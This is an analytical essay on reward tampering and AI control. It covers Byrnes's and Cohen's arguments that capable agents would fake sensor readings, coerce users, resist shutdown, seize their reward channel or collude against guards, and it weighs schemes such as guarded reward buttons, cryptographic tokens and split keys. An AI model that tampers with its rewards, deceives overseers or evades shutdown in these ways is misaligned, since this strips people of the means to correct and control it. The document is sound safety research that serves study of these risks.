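The labels are grounded in Silver and Sutton's sense, since they record how an attempt turned out, but the channel still depends on a human judge. Although nobody had to score the 2016 door task, the more impressive robot of 2025 learned from human reward feedback and corrections.

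Work from 2026 uses a similar mix of feedback. *DexPIE* (2026) lists hand-written reward functions, vision-language models that score what a robot does, and labels for each stage of a task as current methods. In *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026), a model learns to predict when the operator will take over, so each takeover also signals what to avoid in later attempts. That robot's hand has 16 joints. Robots with simple grippers can learn well on real hardware within hours, but the same approach takes far longer with a hand this complex.

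These experiments are good evidence that physical rewards can teach useful skills. They provide little evidence about tampering, because the robots had few opportunities for it. Turning the valve was nearly the only way the robot hand could affect the motor's reading.

### Rewards from a laboratory bench

Laboratories seem well suited to measured rewards, since an experiment already ends in a measurement. Silver and Sutton imagine an agent that controls a robotic arm, runs its own experiments and learns from the results. They expect such agents to speed up the discovery of materials and drugs, but describe no laboratory that already works this way.

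If the goal is a stronger material, the reward could include tensile strength, the greatest pulling force a sample withstands divided by its cross-sectional area. The agent chooses a recipe, the arm makes a sample, and a machine pulls it until it breaks, so nobody has to judge whether the recipe looked promising. If a sample with an area of 10 square millimetres breaks at 5,000 newtons, its strength is 500 megapascals.

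But the score also depends on the area. If the agent records the area as 5 square millimetres, the same sample scores 1,000 megapascals. A second laboratory could catch the error by measuring the sample again, as long as it doesn't use measurements supplied by the agent.

Silver and Sutton's example of a reward for stronger materials uses measurements from a simulator. This saves time, but the agent can exploit the simulator's mistakes, and it gets no credit for a material whose strength the simulator underestimates, which is another kind of ceiling. Physical tests avoid this ceiling but take longer. Silver and Sutton see a safety benefit in the delay, because a drug trial can't finish overnight, and this may naturally limit how fast AI improves itself.

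The delay has a drawback they don't mention, since honest success may take much longer than cheating. A person's resting heart rate takes weeks of exercise to fall, but an agent can falsify a step count in an afternoon. An agent that discounts later rewards therefore has an extra reason to cheat.

### The tracker on the paint shaker

Steven Byrnes agrees that agents could gain superhuman abilities mainly from experience, which is why he finds the reward scheme alarming. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) describes how a powerful agent could raise a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps. It could take the user's tracker and attach it to a paint shaker, drug the user to increase sleep, or force the user to do endless cardio under threat of death and prevent anyone from switching the agent off.

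In the simple formula above, a shaker that registers 100 steps a minute produces 144,000 steps a day and earns 144 points, several times what any real exercise routine earns. A designer could cap the reward at 10,000 steps, but an agent with a reluctant user might still earn more on many days by using the shaker. A location sensor would help more, since it would be suspicious for a tracker to record 10,000 steps without leaving the garage.

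Forced exercise is different because the measurements are correct. The user really takes the steps, and their resting heart rate may fall. The reward is misspecified because it leaves out the user's freedom. Byrnes gives a similar example about a user who wants to learn Spanish over five years. The agent could earn or steal money around the world in case it helps with the lessons, or bribe or threaten whoever runs the final exam.

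### Can the user correct the reward?

Silver and Sutton reply that the reward function doesn't have to stay fixed. If an agent is told to make paperclips and people become worried, the upper level can change the reward long before the agent has used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to the way people revise the goals they set for one another when someone games the system. They concede that this does not guarantee perfect alignment. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver says that much more research is needed to make such systems safe.

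Robotics offers some support for this reply. The walking robot's designers added penalties when it kept failing in the same ways, and Luo and colleagues add training images when their classifier makes mistakes. Byrnes accepts that this cycle of training an agent, watching it and changing the reward works today, and he expects it to keep working for a while and make a lot of money.

Byrnes thinks relying on users to correct the reward will fail once agents plan well enough to anticipate the correction. An agent that expects its user to change the reward can hide what it is doing or copy itself somewhere the user can't reach. He argues that user feedback doesn't solve this, because a capable agent has reason to influence the feedback too.

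How it would do so depends on what the agent maximises, and Silver and Sutton allow more than one reading. In a footnote, they suggest that the user's feedback could itself be the overall objective. The agent would then gain by pleasing the user, but also by forcing the user to give good ratings. Alternatively, the agent maximises the current combination of signals, and feedback only adjusts their weights. Byrnes pictures this version as two big red buttons, marked "good" and "bad", that tune the weights on a hundred different measurements. He objects that every setting of the weights rewards some kind of dangerous behaviour, so a clever way of choosing between settings doesn't help.

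The fitness formula shows what he means. Suppose the user finds the tracker on the shaker and cuts the reward for steps to zero. Sleep still earns three points an hour, so a normal eight-hour night earns 24 points and a full day of drugged sleep earns 72. The user would have to be awake to lower the reward for sleep too.

Byrnes supports the claim about every setting with examples and a challenge. He says that if someone writes down a reward function, he will explain how an agent could game it. This doesn't prove that no safe combination exists. But Silver and Sutton's sketch doesn't specify a reward function that would meet the challenge, and a user who corrects exploits one at a time has to survive every one of them.

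Silver and Sutton also suggest that an agent could notice when it causes distress and change its behaviour. Byrnes replies that noticing distress is different from caring about it. An agent can learn that its user is miserable and treat this as a fact to plan around, as it would a closed shop. Learning this changes what the agent wants only if its reward or training makes distress matter to it, and then the agent may have a reason to suppress the signs of distress.

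### Better sensors or less power

Using a paint shaker to fake a walk is mainly a measurement problem. Engineers know how to build more sensors and surprise checks, which would make faking harder. Forcing a user to exercise is also partly a measurement problem, because a better reward would count the user's consent. No sensor for consent exists, but a questionnaire would be enough if the assistant couldn't punish users for their answers.

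That condition is about the agent's power. If an assistant with the fitness reward can only send text messages, the user can ignore bad advice, report it and get the reward changed. A mistake in the formula may become impossible to correct if the agent controls the user's front door, bank account and medicine. Even a perfect record of what the user said would be little use if the user was afraid to say anything else, and in the extreme case the agent seizes the whole reward channel.

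Limiting the agent's power would therefore make imperfect rewards much safer, but it would also give up some of what Silver and Sutton want. They want agents that act on their own over long periods, and they acknowledge that this leaves people fewer chances to intervene. Byrnes agrees that a short-term goal, such as better fitness over the next hour, might reduce the danger. But he thinks it would sacrifice the long-term planning that makes these agents valuable.

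He also does not want to rely on guarding an agent that would coerce its user if it could, because the guards would have to keep up as the agent became more capable. He would prefer a reward function that makes the agent care about people for their own sake. He works on this problem full-time and says that neither he nor anyone else has a good plan for it.

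## The case that a capable agent will seize the channel

Byrnes's paint shaker and forced exercise each exploit a particular reward. The theory of ideal agents provides a more general argument that a capable enough agent would take over the channel whatever the reward was for.

### AIXI and the key

AIXI, the ideal planner Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, considers every computer program that could have produced its past observations and rewards, and treats each one as a hypothesis about the world. A program n bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler hypotheses count for more. AIXI works out how much reward each program predicts for each plan, then follows the plan with the highest weighted average. No computer can carry out the full calculation. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter calls the horizon (how far ahead AIXI plans) the only significant arbitrary choice in the definition.

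One of these hypotheses is that reward depends on which key somebody presses on a certain computer. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, point out that this hypothesis is true, so it will probably come to dominate AIXI's beliefs. If there were then some way for AIXI to take over the world and give itself the maximum reward, AIXI would find and use it.

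Suppose AIXI runs the greenhouse, and the keeper presses a key whenever the plants are healthy. At first, the hypotheses "reward follows healthy plants" and "reward follows the key" predict the rewards equally well. But eventually the keeper will press the key by accident or miss a patch of mildew, and the reward will follow the key rather than the health of the plants.

### The delusion box

A *delusion box* is any device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) asks which kinds of ideal agent would use one. In its setup, the agent chooses both an action and a program for the box at each step. The box passes observations through unaltered until the agent changes the program. Eliezer Yudkowsky had made a similar argument about AIXI before the paper, according to GreaterWrong's *Delusion Box*.

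A reward maximiser programs the box to show a reward of 1, the highest possible, at every step. It doesn't have to be sure that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to the box, and r̄ the average reward it expects from honest work if there is one. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most Pr̄ + (1 − P), even if we generously assume that honest work earns a perfect 1 in any world without a box. So the agent will use the box at the latest when

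P > 1/(2 − r̄)

If honest work earns 0.6, the agent switches at a probability of about 71 percent. A real agent could switch much earlier, because the calculation's assumptions favour honest work.

Two of the other agents also use the box. One has a goal defined by its observations, and each step of delay halves the value of reaching it. If it can forge the right observations in three steps but needs ten to get them without the box, it will use the box once it thinks the chance that the box exists is above 1 in 128. The other earns a point for every correct prediction, so it has the box show something perfectly predictable. The exception is an agent that seeks knowledge, which does not keep using the box because it learns nothing from observations it has written itself.

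Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for general AI. But such an agent would be badly suited to a task like gardening, because it has no reason to prefer healthy tomatoes to a disease it could learn from. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) similarly objects that these agents have very specialised aims. It also notes that Ring and Orseau's arguments are not complete proofs, as they acknowledge.

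Ring and Orseau then let the environment change the agent's code. A reward maximiser with a delusion box can collect a reward of 1 at every step as long as its code stays intact, so it only has to protect the code. They show, for a simple case, that its best policy is exactly the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to survive. The box can forge the reward and leave the agent's other observations unchanged, so the agent can still see threats coming.

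However, an agent's drive to survive depends on the range of its rewards. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) shows that changing this range can turn an agent like AIXI from suicidal to stubbornly self-preserving. If death brings no further reward or punishment, an agent whose rewards run from 0 to 1 does better by staying alive, while one whose rewards run from −1 to 0 does better by dying.

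### If tampering is always available

Some agents don't have to search for a way to tamper. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) consider an agent that can always tamper to earn the maximum reward of 1, while honest actions earn at most some smaller amount r. Each honest step earns at least 1 − r less than tampering. The agent can't make up the difference later, because an agent that keeps tampering earns the maximum at every step. Tampering is therefore better at every discount factor, so making the agent care only about the next reward doesn't prevent it.

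In one test of this claim, small language models graded their own work. When that grade was the reward, Llama-3.1-8B's reward for writing summaries rose to about 0.95, but its measured accuracy was only about 0.05. When the reward was an outside measure instead, accuracy reached about 0.20. The result isn't surprising, since the models had to give a grade anyway and nobody tried to stop them from giving a high one.

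Limiting the total reward an agent can get by tampering changes how an ideal agent behaves, but it may not change how a real learner does. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained simulated agents to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents earned one reward for finishing and another for relieving simulated needs, such as the need to explore. The second could total at most 0.75 per episode, because an agent can't relieve more need than it starts with. An extra action reset all the needs to zero.

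On every layout Metoyer checked, an agent could earn more by finishing the task than by any amount of tampering without finishing. The best policies pressed the reset once or twice and still reached the goal. But trained agents solved the task in only 2 of 80 runs when they had the reset, compared with 71 of 80 without it. With the reset, their behaviour stayed close to random. Deducting 0.1 points per press led them to solve the task in every run. These agents failed because they learned badly, so their failure is not evidence that a better planner would also leave the task unfinished.

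### A magic box and a camera

Most real agents have no reset action or delusion box within reach. Cohen and colleagues (2022) argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would look for a way to tamper anyway. They begin with a thought experiment that removes the problem of misspecification by supposing a magic box that always correctly reports how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the display, software reads the number from the picture, and the agent receives it as its reward.

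The agent has to learn how its actions lead to reward, and at least two world models fit its experience. According to the *distal model*, the reward equals the number on the box. According to the *proximal model*, it equals the number that the camera sees. As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, the two models fit every past reward equally well. (There are others, such as a model in which the reward equals the number that travels down the wire.)

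The agent can tell the two models apart with a sheet of paper. It writes a 1 on the paper and holds it in front of the camera while the box shows 0.6. The computer gets its number from the camera, so the reward will be 1, which shows that the distal model is wrong. From then on, the agent has reason to control what the camera sees, and the state of the world matters to it only if it affects the picture.

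So perfecting the measurement doesn't solve the problem. Cohen dislikes the term "specification gaming" because it suggests that designers could avoid the problem by specifying the reward more carefully. If the agent instead believed the distal model, it would try to improve the world. It might still seek power to do that, but by assumption the box would register any harm.

In an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen sets out six assumptions behind the argument:

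1. The agent comes up with hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it understands when information is worth paying for.
3. It does not start with a large bias towards the distal model.
4. It can test the two models cheaply.
5. Some course of action would let it gain enough power to control its reward, and it can find that course of action.
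6. It can beat less capable opponents in any contest that it is possible to win.

The first four imply that the agent will run the test and then try to control the channel if it can. The last two imply that it will succeed, even if people try to stop it.

### Would the agent consider the proximal model?

To argue that an advanced agent can form good hypotheses, Cohen starts with one that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to spend the first few rounds of each game guessing what scores points and testing its guesses. Much useful work is similar. An assistant given a new job, for example, has to find out what its employer wants. Cohen argues that if people can think of the proximal model, so can a very advanced agent.

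This assumption does not hold for a narrower program. A robot that has learned only to water tomatoes may never need to work out where its reward comes from. Alex Turner goes further and argues that "reward is not the optimization target" of trained agents in general. Cohen replies that an agent is unlikely to become far better than any person at maximising reward without trying to maximise it.

A chess program is a good counterexample to the assumption about bias, as Cohen says. The distal model, "I get a reward when I win", is very simple. The proximal model has to include planet Earth, a computer that simulates a chess game, and some way to make that computer record a win that never happened. The program could hardly test the proximal model either, since it can only move pieces. A rational chess program should therefore assume the distal model.

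Under AIXI's prior, a proximal model that takes 30 more bits to write down than the distal model starts with about a billionth of its weight. But the gap shrinks if the agent needs most of those bits anyway. A robot that repairs its own cameras already has a detailed model of how pictures reach a computer, so the proximal model needs few extra bits. The chess objection therefore holds for chess, and perhaps for a simple watering robot, but is much weaker for an agent with a broad range of jobs.

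One of Cohen's interviewers suggested that the designers hold paper in front of the camera during training and press a button to mark those readings as false. Cohen answered that this rules out only the simplest proximal model. The agent can switch to "reward is what the camera sees, unless somebody presses the button", which fits all the new data. Under that model, it also has reason to keep people away from the button.

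Still, the new proximal model is longer than the old one, while the distal model hasn't changed. Cohen thinks designers might be able to repeat such moves until the agent no longer takes the proximal model seriously, and would like people to investigate this. If each move added ten bits, three of them would reduce the proximal model's weight by a factor of about a billion. However, a short rule such as "unless somebody cancels the reading" could cover many cases, and then each new case would add almost nothing to the model's length. Cohen's answer shows that marking false readings isn't enough by itself, but the approach could still work.

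### What a test is worth

The assumptions about rational planning and cheap tests decide whether the agent bothers to find out. Suppose honest work earns 0.6 points per step, a captured channel earns 1, and the test takes three steps that earn nothing. Let p be the probability of the proximal model and N the number of steps left. If the test confirms the proximal model, the agent captures the channel. Otherwise it goes back to work. Its expected total is

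(N − 3)(0.6 + 0.4p)

compared with 0.6N if it never tests.

| Probability of the proximal model | Steps left | Expected total with a test | Expected total without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One half | 1,000 | 797.6 | 600 |
| One half | 5 | 1.6 | 3 |
| One in a billion | 1,000 | 598.2 | 600 |

With even odds and 1,000 steps, the agent gains almost 200 points by testing. With five steps left, the test uses up most of its time, and it does better to keep working. With odds of one in a billion, it gives up 1.8 points for an expected gain of less than a millionth of a point. (Cohen's own example of a pointless test combines billion-to-one odds with only five remaining rewards.)

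Whether the test is worthwhile depends on both the bias and the horizon. At even odds, it is worthwhile if more than 12 steps remain. At one in a billion, about 4.5 billion steps must remain, which is more than 500,000 years at one step an hour. That seems safe enough for a greenhouse, but an agent that valued all future rewards equally and expected to run forever would still find the test worthwhile.

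The assumption that an agent gives up little reward by testing can therefore fail if the agent's horizon is short. Cohen agrees that a sufficiently myopic agent shouldn't behave as he predicts. The assumption can also fail if people watch the agent closely. In the first row of the table, if there were a 25 percent chance that someone would notice the paper and switch the agent off before it earned anything more, the expected total would fall to about 598, just below the 600 from honest work. Cohen expects a brilliant agent to think of experiments that risk less reward, such as ones that nobody would notice.

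A test can also be risky because the agent can't undo it. In Hutter's example, the first action leads either to heaven, where every later reward is 1, or to hell, where every later reward is 0. The agent can't know beforehand which action leads where, so no agent can be sure of doing well. A test with a sheet of paper is much less dangerous, but the agent may not know whether a new experiment is as safe.

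But accidents can provide the same information without a test. If a fly lands on the lens and the software reads 0.8 as 0.3, the agent gets 0.3, and the distal model's prediction is wrong. The agent then doesn't need to understand the value of testing. Designers who rely on the agent having too much to lose from testing would also have to prevent such accidents, or mark the resulting readings as false.

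Cohen has designed an agent to violate the assumption about rational planning, though he thinks ordinary progress in reinforcement learning would probably produce agents that satisfy it. He also describes a pessimistic agent that plans for the worst of its plausible world models, as the most cautious plant-watering robot did. If it considers enough models, at least one will predict a bad result for any radically new plan, including a takeover. If every option looks bad, the agent asks a human mentor to act for it.

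With the mentor's help, such an agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. Cohen also hopes it could do better by trying strategies that no plausible world model predicts will turn out badly. He points to RAMBO, a practical method that trains two neural networks against each other. One is trained to find actions that earn a high reward, and the other to find a world model that predicts a low reward and still fits the data reasonably well. Choosing the right amount of pessimism is difficult, because too much would make the agent ask for help all the time.

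### Why a sheet of paper is not enough

An agent that has confirmed the proximal model could leave the paper in front of the camera, but people would soon remove it. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes an agent that is rewarded when its camera detects a smile. The agent glues a photograph of a smiling person to the lens, and might then eliminate anyone who could remove the photograph. Cohen compares the agent's fixation to a heroin addiction that doesn't impair its planning.

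In an article that The Decoder republished, Cohen and Hutter add asteroids and cosmic rays to people as threats to the agent's reward. They argue that the agent could always use more energy to make its reward a little safer, so it would compete with people for "every joule of usable energy on Earth". In the interview, Cohen gives the example of an agent that raises its chance of receiving the maximum reward from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷.

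The value of this improvement again depends on the agent's horizon. It is worth 0.0009 points to an agent with 1,000 steps left, and about 7,900 points to one that counts hourly rewards for a million years. With the shorter horizon, even a tiny loss of reward from making the improvement would outweigh the gain. The fortress argument therefore applies only to an agent with a very long horizon and almost no penalty for using resources. Designers could add a penalty, but if it reaches the agent as a lower reward, an agent that controls the channel can remove it.

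An agent too weak to protect the channel should behave well. Suppose people would permanently switch it off after a failed attempt to seize the channel. In the worked example, honest work already earns 0.6, so an attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 60 percent. Years of good behaviour could therefore mean that the agent pursues the referent, or that it hasn't yet had a good enough opportunity.

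The argument assumes that some plan would give the agent enough power. The easiest way to make that assumption false is to limit what the agent can do, for instance by sealing it in a room with its operator. A chess program has so few possible actions that there may be no such plan. But for a household robot with internet access, it would be hard to show that every possible plan fails.

### Could the agent just edit its memory?

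Cohen's interviewers asked whether an agent that can build defences against comets could simply change its own code, writing the maximum reward into a memory cell and leaving the rest of the world alone. This would be much easier than taking over the world, so perhaps the agent would do it first and stop there.

Cohen replies that the edit is not enough for an agent that cares about long-term reward, because somebody could notice the next day and switch the computer off. The agent would also have to make sure that nobody can reset the cell, which brings back all the reasons to seize power. It would not gain by erasing its memories of low rewards either, since no world model consistent with its past predicts more reward from doing so.

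This answer works for a long-term planner that predicts how people will respond, but not for an agent that only wants a high reward for the next hour. That agent might edit the cell and do nothing else. Less capable agents might also edit the cell too early and get caught. Cohen considers such failures strategically unimportant, because people could shut the agents down. But the failures would warn designers, and might give them a chance to change the design before a more careful agent arrived.

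### Could rival agents keep one another in check?

Cohen's last assumption would fail if people had help from other machines. A group of capable agents could guard the channel, or each agent could watch the rest. Cohen doubts this would work, because each guard would seize its own reward channel if it could. The most capable agent could offer to secure the maximum reward for all of them, and the others would only have to keep quiet. Two equally capable agents could also build a fortress together, since a defence against comets would protect both.

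Cohen thinks that rewarding one agent for thwarting the other would create an unstable balance. He compares it to two people shooting basketballs from opposite sides of the court, where safety depends on the balls colliding above the basket every time. If either player slips, the other scores. He also doubts that the contest would be a long struggle between two agents that each control half the world's infrastructure. The agents might start by influencing people through text, in which case one could lose most of its power as soon as people stopped trusting it.

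This is a good objection to guards with the same design as the agent they watch. But a guard that earns 0.9 per step for honest work, and would lose everything if the deal failed, should accept only if it is more than 90 percent confident that the other agent will keep its promise. A reward for reporting the offer would raise the confidence it needs. And a guard that counts only today's rewards, or that only imitates a careful human inspector, has little reason to accept a promise of reward forever. Cohen's reply doesn't settle whether people could build guards like these that were also capable enough to catch the agent.

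### Staying close to what people do

Designers could also accept a less capable agent, such as an *imitation learner*, which predicts what a person would do in its situation and does that. It receives no reward, so it doesn't have to work out where reward comes from. And since no person has ever taken over the world, a good imitation shouldn't either. Cohen would ideally like developers to ignore his other suggestions and use only imitation. He expects some won't, because an imitator can't do much better than the people it copies.

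Jessica Taylor proposed a compromise called a *quantilizer*, which imitates only the better part of what people do. For example, it might choose actions as a person would in the best 10 percent of cases, measured by reward. A stricter version that uses only the best trillionth of cases could be much more useful and should still avoid anything a person would never do.

That guarantee depends on an extremely accurate imitation. Suppose the learner is unsure what a person would do in a slightly unfamiliar situation, and gives a one-in-a-million chance to a strange plan that no person would follow. If the plan's expected reward is very high, it can fill the entire best trillionth, because a millionth is a million times larger than a trillionth. The quantilizer would then choose that plan every time, like an ordinary reward maximiser. Cohen suggests an imitator that gives probability only to actions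 it is confident a person would take, and asks for another demonstration when it is unsure.

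## The case for a guarded button or token

An agent that would seize its reward channel if it could may still do useful work as long as it can't. Suppose the greenhouse robot wants only to have its button pressed, and the keeper has the button in an office the robot can't enter. If she presses it only when the plants are healthy, the robot has to look after them to get what it wants. She can use this method without giving the robot good aims, but only if the office is very secure.

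### How to make an agent want a press

In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes compares the button to an addictive drug. He has in mind a planner with a learned value function that goes on learning while it works, as a human brain does. His procedure comes to five steps:

1. Let the agent learn how the world works, for instance from videos in a closed-off training environment.
2. Switch off every other source of reward, such as a bonus for satisfying curiosity, and reset the value function to zero. (Making the other rewards much smaller than the button's may be enough.)
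3. Give the agent a video feed of the button.
4. Press the button a few times.
5. Offer presses in exchange for work, and keep every promise.

The agent has to experience some presses to start wanting them, just as a person has to take a drug to get addicted to it. Byrnes thinks a few presses are enough. AlphaZero needed millions of rewards to get good at Go, but a person who has eaten one delicious meal at a restaurant can plan skilfully to eat there again, even working out which bus to take during roadworks.

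Credit assignment can easily link the reward to the button press, because the AI always sees the press on the video feed just before the reward arrives. Researchers disagree about whether training would reliably make the AI want the button pressed. Byrnes thinks most goals are hard to instil, including a wish to be helpful, but he treats the button as an unusually easy case.

A commenter objected that human addicts often want to stop wanting the drug, so a clever agent might remove its own craving. Byrnes replied that addicts want to stop because the drug competes with everything else they care about, which is why his procedure switches off the agent's other drives. He compared the result to clinical depression, in which music, friends and curiosity lose their appeal, except that one thing still appeals strongly.

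### A billion dollars and a year's wait

In Byrnes's main example, the operator gives the agent a bank account containing $100,000. She promises to press the button if she can later withdraw $1 billion from the account, but she will wait a year after the withdrawal before pressing it. During that year she checks for lawbreaking and "any other funny business". She alone decides what counts, so the agent should ask in advance if it isn't sure.

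The operator doesn't have to understand how the agent made the money. A withdrawal is easy to verify, and she can hire lawyers and accountants to do the checks. The year also gives the police or an angry public time to expose harm that she missed. So the agent has a reason to avoid any offence that might come to light within the year, but not an offence that it expects to stay hidden for longer.

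The delay works only if the agent is patient. With the greenhouse robot's discount factor of 0.99 per hour, a press a year away is worth practically nothing. An agent that discounts by 10 percent a year values it at about 91 percent of an immediate press, so it would probably wait. But an agent that can wait a year for a press can also spend a year preparing to steal the button, and Cohen's argument that an agent would seize the channel is strongest for agents with long horizons. A longer audit therefore catches more but requires a more patient agent, which is harder to guard against.

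Byrnes assumes that the agent can't yet brainwash the operator, kidnap her children, steal the button or send copies of itself around the internet. He admits that this is rather implausible for an agent that can earn $1 billion on its own, and suggests a smaller job instead, such as making a successful app.

### Buying a better plan

Byrnes doesn't expect any lock to hold forever, but it might hold long enough for the operator to find a replacement. She could ask the agent for a better method of alignment (giving an AI the aims its designers intend) and press the button if she likes the answer. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, similarly suggests that temporary controls on an AI may help people reach a more stable situation.

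Byrnes sees two ways this could go wrong. The agent might write a plan that convinces the operator but doesn't work, a danger that hardly arises with a bank withdrawal. Or it might find stealing the button easier than solving the problem. To reduce the first risk, he suggests using two copies of the agent. One proposes a plan, the other attacks it, and the operator presses the button of whichever is more convincing.

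He finds this idea more interesting than he used to, but still expects it to fail. Both debaters would gain more by controlling the buttons than by winning the debate, so they have a reason to cooperate against the operator, like Cohen's rival agents. Persuading someone to give an agent internet access is also probably easier than solving alignment and explaining the solution.

Byrnes calls the approach "a terrible plan" and wants people to abandon it. He analyses it because he expects people to be tempted by it, and because it looks less bad as one stage of a larger plan. He isn't sure what the agent would do if it escaped. It might force people to press the button repeatedly, drug them until they wanted to, or build a robot to press it. But he is fairly sure the agent would threaten humanity, because people with any real power could destroy the button.

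### A button that nobody should press

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom proposes almost the reverse of Byrnes's arrangement. The agent's final goal is that a particular red button in a bunker is never pressed. The button does nothing, and Bostrom says it could be made of Play-Doh. The agent serves its operators because it believes this makes them less likely to press the button.

This removes most of the reward channel. The agent has no wire to cut or memory cell to overwrite, and it never has to find out whether anyone has pressed the button, so the goal doesn't have to be perceptible, in Kosoy's terms. But the agent could still achieve the goal by force, for instance by filling the bunker with concrete. The operators have to guard this button as carefully as Byrnes's, but here they do so to make sure they can reach it themselves.

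Bostrom refines the idea by replacing the button with *cryptographic reward tokens*. Before the agent exists, its designers generate a set of secret numbers, the tokens, that serve as keys to ciphers. They build the ciphers into the agent's motivation system so that it values receiving the tokens. The designers store the tokens securely and can destroy them quickly if the agent tries to take them. As long as the agent cooperates, they hand the tokens over at a steady rate. If the cryptography holds, the agent can't make its own tokens, because an invented number won't work as a key.

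### What each token is worth

Bostrom also limits how much the agent can gain. Utility is a number that measures how well an outcome satisfies the agent's goal. The first token gives the agent 99 percent of the most utility it could ever have, the second gives it 99 percent of what remains, and so on. If the maximum is 1, the first three tokens are worth 0.99, 0.0099 and 0.000099, and all later tokens together are worth a millionth. A plan to secure a billion future tokens therefore gains the agent almost nothing and puts the next token at risk.

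Bostrom supposes that the agent always sees at least a 2 percent risk of forfeiting the next token if it rebels, and less than a 1 percent risk if it cooperates. If a forfeited token is worth nothing and the designers then destroy all the others, a rebel has at most a 98 percent chance of getting everything, so rebelling is worth at most 0.98 of the total. An agent that cooperates has at least a 99 percent chance of getting the next token, which holds 99 percent of the total value. That token alone makes cooperating worth at least 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, which is at least 0.0001 more than rebelling.

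The margin is wider if the agent also counts the tokens after the next one. Let q be the chance that each token arrives. Once the agent has a token, it faces the same choice with a hundredth as much at stake, so the value V of cooperating forever satisfies

V = q(0.99 + 0.01V)

| Risk of losing each token while cooperating | Cooperation, next token only | Cooperation, all tokens | Rebellion at 2% risk, at most |
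| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.9801 | 0.9899 | 0.98 |
| 3% | 0.9603 | 0.9697 | 0.98 |

If the agent sees a 3 percent chance that the operator won't deliver the reward, rebellion has the higher expected value whichever way the agent counts reward. Making the first token worth 99.9 percent of the maximum wouldn't help, because the agent would still be comparing a 97 percent chance of nearly the maximum if it cooperates with a 98 percent chance of the maximum if it rebels.

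The scheme looks fragile with these numbers mainly because this rebel almost always succeeds. If guards stopped half of all attempts, rebellion would be worth at most 0.5. The agent should then cooperate even if it thinks there is a 49 percent chance that the operator will break her promise, since 0.51 × 0.99 is about 0.505. The bounded utility therefore does little to encourage cooperation unless the guards are reasonably good.

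*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) applies the same idea to money. It proposes training AIs to value w dollars at roughly 1 − e^(−0.01w), which never rises above 1 however rich the AI gets. Suppose such an AI thinks a rebellion has a 50 percent chance of success and its developers have a 51 percent chance of paying what they promise. An offer of about $394 is then enough to make it cooperate, even if a successful rebellion would win it the universe. At the same odds, an AI whose utility rose in proportion to its resources would demand about 98 percent of the universe. Even if it were certain of being paid, it would demand more than half.

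### What the scheme takes for granted

The calculation holds only if an agent that rebels loses every token. If the designers destroyed only the next token, the agent could rebel, fail, return to work and still earn 99 percent of its maximum from the one after that.

The agent must also have more confidence in its operators than in its own chances of beating them. Bostrom lists reasons why it might not: the operators could change their minds, demand more work for the same token, fail to notice that the agent has done its part, or become incapacitated. A commentary on Bostrom's book published by IEET points out that an agent with these worries might take precautions that endanger people. Its goal gives it a reason to keep the tokens coming whatever happens to the operator, who may object to its methods.

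*Risk-Averse AIs* suggests several ways developers could earn AIs' trust. They could make many small payments and never miss one, set up a charitable trust with a legal duty to fulfil reasonable requests from AIs, and reserve a communication channel in which nobody ever makes a false offer. But developers control nearly everything an AI sees, so it may reasonably doubt evidence of past payments. Researchers also make false offers to AIs in experiments, which makes true offers harder to believe.

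The operator has to be able to tell whether the agent is acting in her interest, which Bostrom warns is a significant assumption. If the agent failed but she believed it had succeeded, she would still give it a token.

The argument also assumes that the agent wants nothing besides tokens. Suppose it also has a faint wish to make paperclips, worth 0.001 on the same scale. Before the agent gets its first token, that wish hardly matters. Once it has two, all the remaining tokens together are worth 0.0001, so the paperclips matter ten times as much. *Risk-Averse AIs* raises a similar objection to paying AIs in "points" that their developers control. An AI might value points as intended and still rebel to get something else. The paper proposes paying in money or computing time instead, which the AI could use for almost any goal it turns out to have.

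Bostrom writes of giving an AI a final goal or a utility function, but Byrnes makes the more basic objection that nobody knows how to install a chosen goal in a trained system. Without a way to do that, the precise 99 percent scheme won't work. Neither will the inert button, because an agent can't learn from experience to care about a button that does nothing and that nobody ever presses.

Byrnes thinks designers can still use tokens if they train an agent to want them by rewarding it when they arrive, as he proposes for the button. But this brings back the reward channel, because some software has to check the token's number and issue the reward, and an agent that can edit that software can get the reward without the number. Byrnes would keep the agent away from its own source code and reward channel, but he doesn't expect that to work against a superintelligence. He considers tokens only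 marginally better than a button on a wall.

### Splitting the keys and hiding the button

Designers could divide control of the reward among several people. In an *M-of-N* scheme, which Byrnes mentions as a possible improvement, at least M of the N key holders must act together to release a token.

Suppose five people each hold a key, any three keys release a token, and the agent has a 10 percent chance of bribing or threatening each person into handing over a key. The agent then has about a 0.9 percent chance of getting enough keys. Splitting the keys can also make rewards more reliable. If each holder has a 10 percent chance of being ill or unreachable on the day, the agent fails to receive a token it has earned only about 0.9 percent of the time. Requiring all five keys would make theft nearly impossible, but the agent would fail to receive an earned token 41 percent of the time, and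 an agent that noticed this would have much less reason to cooperate.

These figures apply only if each holder gives in or holds out independently. An argument or threat that works on one holder may well work on the others, so a very persuasive agent gets past five people more easily than calculated.

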